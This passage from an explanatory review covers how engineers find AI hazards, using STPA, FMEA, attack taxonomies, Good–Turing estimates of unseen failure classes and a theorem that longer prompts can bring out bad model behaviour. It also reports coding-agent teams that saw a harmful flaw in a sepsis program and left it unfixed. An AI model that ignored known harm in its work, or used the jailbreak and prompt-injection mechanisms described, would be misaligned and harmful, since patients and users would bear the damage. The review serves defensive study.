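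In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) provide prompts for finding the causes of hazards in systems that contain AI. They stress that an AI can work exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. They limit the prompts to a single AI in a simple control loop and leave teams of agents for later work.

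### Would either method have predicted how teams of agents fail?

A November 2026 study is a harder test for both methods. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. The lowest average cost that met the 95% target was (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

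Each team had a project manager that divided the work and eight coders that each wrote one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points lower.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

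| Behaviour taken into account | Single agent's lead over teams (safety score from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.241 |
| Testing | 0.184 |
| Testing and noticing | 0.168 |
| Testing, noticing and trying to fix | 0.039 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, and the largest drop comes with the attempt to fix. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support each positive label with a quotation. On the news task, the behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

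Ordinary FMEA would probably have missed this failure, because every coder can finish its own part correctly. The headings in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* come closer to identifying it, but they might have led an engineer to the wrong remedies. An engineer might have responded to "communication failures" by adding a group chat, and to "unclear escalation paths" by requiring coders to report problems to the manager. Srinivasan and colleagues tried both on the sepsis task. The chat helped two of the stronger models somewhat, and the reporting rule didn't close the gap.

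STPA does better because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check the controllers' responsibilities for gaps. An engineer who diagrammed this team would find that the manager assigns tasks and the coders write their parts, but nobody is responsible for correcting the finished program when it misses too many patients. The natural remedy is to give one agent that responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a safety lead with the authority to change any file was one of the most reliable fixes, especially when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system.

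But the engineer could also have tried to fill the gap by making all eight coders responsible. That looks even safer on the diagram, but it didn't work in the sepsis experiment. To foresee this, the engineer would have had to realise that a coder might see a fault and leave it alone because it treats the fault as somebody else's job. Psychologists described the same behaviour in human bystanders in 1968, but STPA doesn't include it. Carlucci and colleagues had found duties without a named owner five months earlier, though these were duties within the company, and their diagram has only one coding agent.

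### Does a general-purpose model have an intended behaviour?

An engineer can identify a wrong command only by knowing the right one, which is easy for a brake but harder for a chatbot. If a user describes headlights that send him messages, playing along is appropriate when he is writing a novel but harmful when he believes the story. Nobody can specify the correct behaviour for everything people might ask a chatbot to do.

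One reply is to build narrower agents. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, accept that precise requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent, and adapt STPA to an agent that only resolves calendar clashes. In their example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. Doshi and colleagues derive two rules by considering who has a stake in the calendar and what they value. An email must not contain anything that should be kept private from its recipient, and after every change the agent must send one email to each person attending.

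They want a separate program to enforce these rules by checking every tool call. In a mathematical model of the system, an automatic search covered every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It found leaks without the rules and none with them. They hadn't yet built the program, and it would depend on correct labels, because the rule won't protect the appointment if it is marked as public.

STPA starts from losses, so it also needs less of a specification than the objection implies. A company doesn't have to define good code to know it doesn't want its live database deleted. Carlucci and colleagues report that they could use standard STPA on their coding agent, though they modelled the company around the agent, where people's roles are much clearer than a model's.

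This argument is strongest when the loss comes from an action that ordinary software can recognise, such as a deletion or an email. The rule "Don't encourage delusions" is just as easy to write down, but only a person or another model could judge whether a reply breaks it, and either may get it wrong. The developer could be more certain of controls that don't require judging each reply, such as a limit on conversation length.

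## Can a list of model failures ever be complete, and what use is an incomplete one?

A list of failures can be complete if its classes are broad enough. Security engineers often classify harm by its consequence, as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which are three of the properties that STRIDE's threats violate. Nearly everything that can go wrong with the email assistant's data fits one of these classes.

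Harm to people outside the system is harder to place. The owner who sends abuse to a neighbour causes none of the three losses. Huwyler adds legal and reputational losses, which would at least cover the harm to the company. Adding "any other harm" would make the list complete, but an engineer couldn't use that category.

A division by mechanism is more useful and never closes. Suppose the consequence is that a stranger receives the owner's private mail.

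| Mechanism | Possible defence |
|---|---|
| A message contains hidden instructions | Limit the addresses that the assistant can write to |
| The model fills in the wrong address | Show the owner each new recipient |
| A thief logs in with the owner's password | Require a code from the owner's phone |
| Something nobody has thought of | Unknown |

Every row is a loss of confidentiality, so the confidentiality class already covered the first row before language models existed. But an engineer can work out what to test only from the mechanisms, and nobody can prove that the last row is empty.

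People who build taxonomies usually want them to be both comprehensive and explanatory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses criteria from Nickerson and colleagues that include both. It calls its own taxonomy comprehensive because it covers the attackers described in AI companies' current safety policies and in the relevant literature. This shows only that the taxonomy fits attackers already described, and it could still miss one that nobody has described. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) allows for gaps by planning updates as new threats emerge.

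An engineer can also use both divisions at once. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) labels each threat to an agent with the security property it violates, the part of the system it affects and the trust boundary it involves. The security property identifies the consequence, and the other two labels show where to look.

### Why nobody can list every harmful prompt

The narrowest possible list would contain every prompt that makes a model misbehave. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that makes such a list hopeless under certain assumptions. Roughly, if a model can show a behaviour at all, some long enough prompt will make that behaviour likely.

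They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The bad writer has some weight, however small (α > 0).
- The bad writer stays bad. After any prompt, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.
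- The two writers stay distinguishable. However much the bad writer has written, its next sentence favours the bad writer over the good one by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most:

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) ÷ β

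In the proof, the prompt is evidence about which writer is writing. Each sentence in the bad writer's style multiplies the odds of the bad writer by about e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 3, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 20, so they are roughly 3 to 1 for the bad writer after five sentences and 66 to 1 after six. With ε = 0.1, the formula also gives six sentences. If further training made the bad writer a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need only nine.

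Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. They couldn't extract a bad writer from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used its text as prompts. Their fitted values predicted that the model would become disagreeable after about three sentences of this text, and it did so at around that length. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The fitted β was about five times larger than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

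The theorem assumes more than that the model can show the behaviour at all. A model that produces a rude sentence by chance once in a million replies may have no component that is consistently rude, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and an attacker still has to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit on prompt length could protect a model in theory.

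Where the assumptions hold, however, blocking known prompts can't work. Wolf and colleagues also show that most prompts in the bad writer's style succeed once they are long enough, so a prompt in that style that is longer than every one on the blocklist will probably succeed. Real models limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is far too large to list them all.

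This doesn't rule out a complete list of classes, because a few classes can cover infinitely many cases, as "odd" and "even" cover all whole numbers. "Text in the style of a badly behaved writer" covers every prompt in the proof, and a developer could train a filter to recognise it. But the theorem doesn't show that this class includes every jailbreak, and a request in Base64 may not resemble a badly behaved writer's style. The engineer can also restrict what the surrounding program does with the model's output, which the theorem doesn't apply to.

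### Estimating the chance of an unseen class

If a list by mechanism stays open, it helps to know how often a new incident will fall outside it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is:

Chance that the next case belongs to an unseen class ≈ number of classes seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

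Here are 100 invented incidents involving the email assistant.

| Class | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a message | 41 |
| Mail sent to the wrong person | 27 |
| Invented facts in a summary | 19 |
| False notes in memory | 9 |
| Four other classes, with one incident each | 4 |

The estimate is 4 ÷ 100, or 4%, because four of the 100 incidents belong to a class that no other incident in the sample shares. Each of those four classes would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99 incidents. If incidents keep arising as they have so far, the chance that the next one belongs to a new class should also be about 4%.

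A hundred incidents are too few for much confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for independent cases. With at least 95% probability, the estimate for N cases is within this distance of the true value:

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ N)

That is 52 percentage points for 100 incidents, which is useless, and 5 points for 10,000. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of classes, so the actual error may be much smaller.

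The estimate also depends on how wide the classes are. If the engineer merges the four rare classes into "other mistakes", no class has exactly one incident and the estimate drops to zero. Classes based on consequence also bring it to zero once the firm has seen a few losses each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, even if the next attack uses a mechanism new to the firm.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest that a developer could count a failure as new if existing fixes wouldn't prevent it. This test is close to asking whether an engineer can tell from a failure's class what to change. It also stops anyone from lowering the estimated probability of new failures by renaming classes.

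They use the idea to decide when a developer can stop testing. A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops at the first good result will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Their procedure calculates an upper limit that holds at every check with 95% probability, so the developer can check as often as they like.

Li and colleagues tried the procedure on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model described the failures, and software grouped them into 538 classes. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have produced an unseen failure. The procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this share had fallen below 10%. The classes came from at most 1,033 failed sessions, fewer than two per class. Broader classes would probably have let testing stop sooner.

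### Why attackers and new features break the estimate

The basic Good–Turing estimate assumes that cases are independent and come from a mix that doesn't change. Attackers break both assumptions. If an attacker sends the same hidden instruction another 900 times, the estimate falls from 4% to 0.4% (4 ÷ 1,000), although the firm has learned nothing about other attacks. If the firm then blocks hidden instructions, attackers have a reason to try something else, and the old incidents no longer indicate what comes next.

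Software testers have a milder version of this problem. *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Many fuzzers use earlier results to choose later inputs. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out that the chance of finding a particular error then rises during the test, and develop estimators that allow for this. The problem is milder for testers because they can inspect how their fuzzer chooses inputs, which a firm can't do with an attacker.

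New features cause a different problem. Li and colleagues' procedure can handle tests that differ from real use if the developer knows by how much. If calendar requests make up 10% of the tests but 30% of real use, the developer gives a new failure in a calendar request three times the weight. This works only if the tests include every kind of request that users will make. When the firm gives the assistant a memory, the earlier tests contain no requests that use it. No weight can make up for that, so the firm has to test the new version.

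The estimate therefore suits accidents in ordinary use of a stable product better than attacks. Even for accidents, Li and colleagues caution that it ignores how much harm a failure does. A 1% chance of an unseen failure could mean a 1% chance of a badly formatted summary or of a deleted database.

### What practitioners get from an incomplete list

An incomplete list can still help a firm decide which known attacks apply to it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked with AI what access outsiders had to their systems. They compared the answers with what the six most studied attacks require.

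| Attack | Access that outsiders need | Share of respondents who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, with full knowledge of the model | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Backdoor (a planted trigger that changes the output) | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, without access to the model | Inputs and outputs | 34.6% |
| Model theft | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

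All six attacks were possible in some systems, but researchers often assumed more access than attackers would have. Most poisoning studies, for example, let the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data, which few respondents' systems would have allowed. A firm would waste effort if it treated every listed attack as equally urgent, but it could use the list to find out who can reach its data. The survey by Grosse and colleagues dates from 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its percentages don't describe today's assistants.

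*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of three methods on a system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. One was based on STRIDE, another on attacks against data, models and inputs, and the third was a tool that draws on ATLAS and other catalogues. The methods turned up different threats and gave limited help with software suppliers and human behaviour.

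But Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues judged coverage against OWASP's top ten, so they couldn't detect a threat missing from both that list and the three methods. Seven of the firm's developers also read the results and rated each method, including on whether it revealed threats they would otherwise have missed. These ratings help show whether a small firm would adopt a method, but developers can't rate a method on threats that they and the method both overlooked.

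Even an incomplete list also gives firms shared names for failures. If two firms both record "indirect prompt injection", they can see that they had the same problem and exchange defences. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues in *MITRE ATLAS*, an assessment from April 2026, that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It bases this on its experience with ATLAS and similar tools, not on a study. Organisations that use the same names can still classify an attack differently, as Anthropic and MITRE did when they chose different ATT&CK techniques for the GTG-1002 campaign.

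Naming the consequences of attacks helps other readers. Huwyler wants engineers to translate attacks into losses that directors and lawyers can price. Someone buying insurance for the email assistant needs to know what a leak would cost, and may not care whether a hidden instruction or a stolen password caused it.

A list also helps a team plan what to detect. For each technique, the team works out what traces an attack would leave, sets an alarm and imitates the attack to see whether the alarm goes off. Cunningham and Dotter's expansion of ATLAS includes tools for imitating attacks. To test the alarm for memory poisoning, the team could send the assistant a harmless message that tries to plant a labelled note. The list doesn't need to be complete for this, because each alarm is useful without the others.

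But a listed threat may not have a test that others can repeat. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* retained only 22 experimental studies of attacks on agents that described their set-up adequately and released code, prompts or similar material.

### Do teams with a taxonomy suffer less harm?

None of the surveys, trials and experiments described here compares incidents at teams that use a taxonomy with incidents at teams that don't, so they can't show that a taxonomy makes incidents rarer or milder. The STRIDE-AI chatbot test came closest, but it had no comparison team working without the method.

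Counting reported incidents wouldn't show whether a taxonomy makes systems safer. A team with a taxonomy might report more incidents than a team without one because it detects attacks the other misses. Companies that adopt taxonomies may also have larger security departments to begin with. A fairer study would assign the taxonomy to some teams at random, then have outsiders attack every team's system in the same ways and measure the damage.

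Some of those attacks should come from classes that the taxonomy omits, because a list may narrow what people look for. Huwyler offers the nine-domain taxonomy to auditors as a "definitive" checklist for completeness. An auditor who took that literally could check the nine domains and look no further. Thoughtworks expects a shared vocabulary to broaden what people look for. A list could have either effect, depending on whether a team keeps looking after working through it.

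Testing only from a list also distorts the Good–Turing estimate. If a firm finds several problems in every listed class, the estimate is zero, but only because nobody looked anywhere else. Testers without a list would give a fairer estimate. If they report 50 problems and 10 are each the only one in their class, about one in five further findings would be in a new class. That would be a good reason to keep testing, although it wouldn't show what an attacker with different skills might find.
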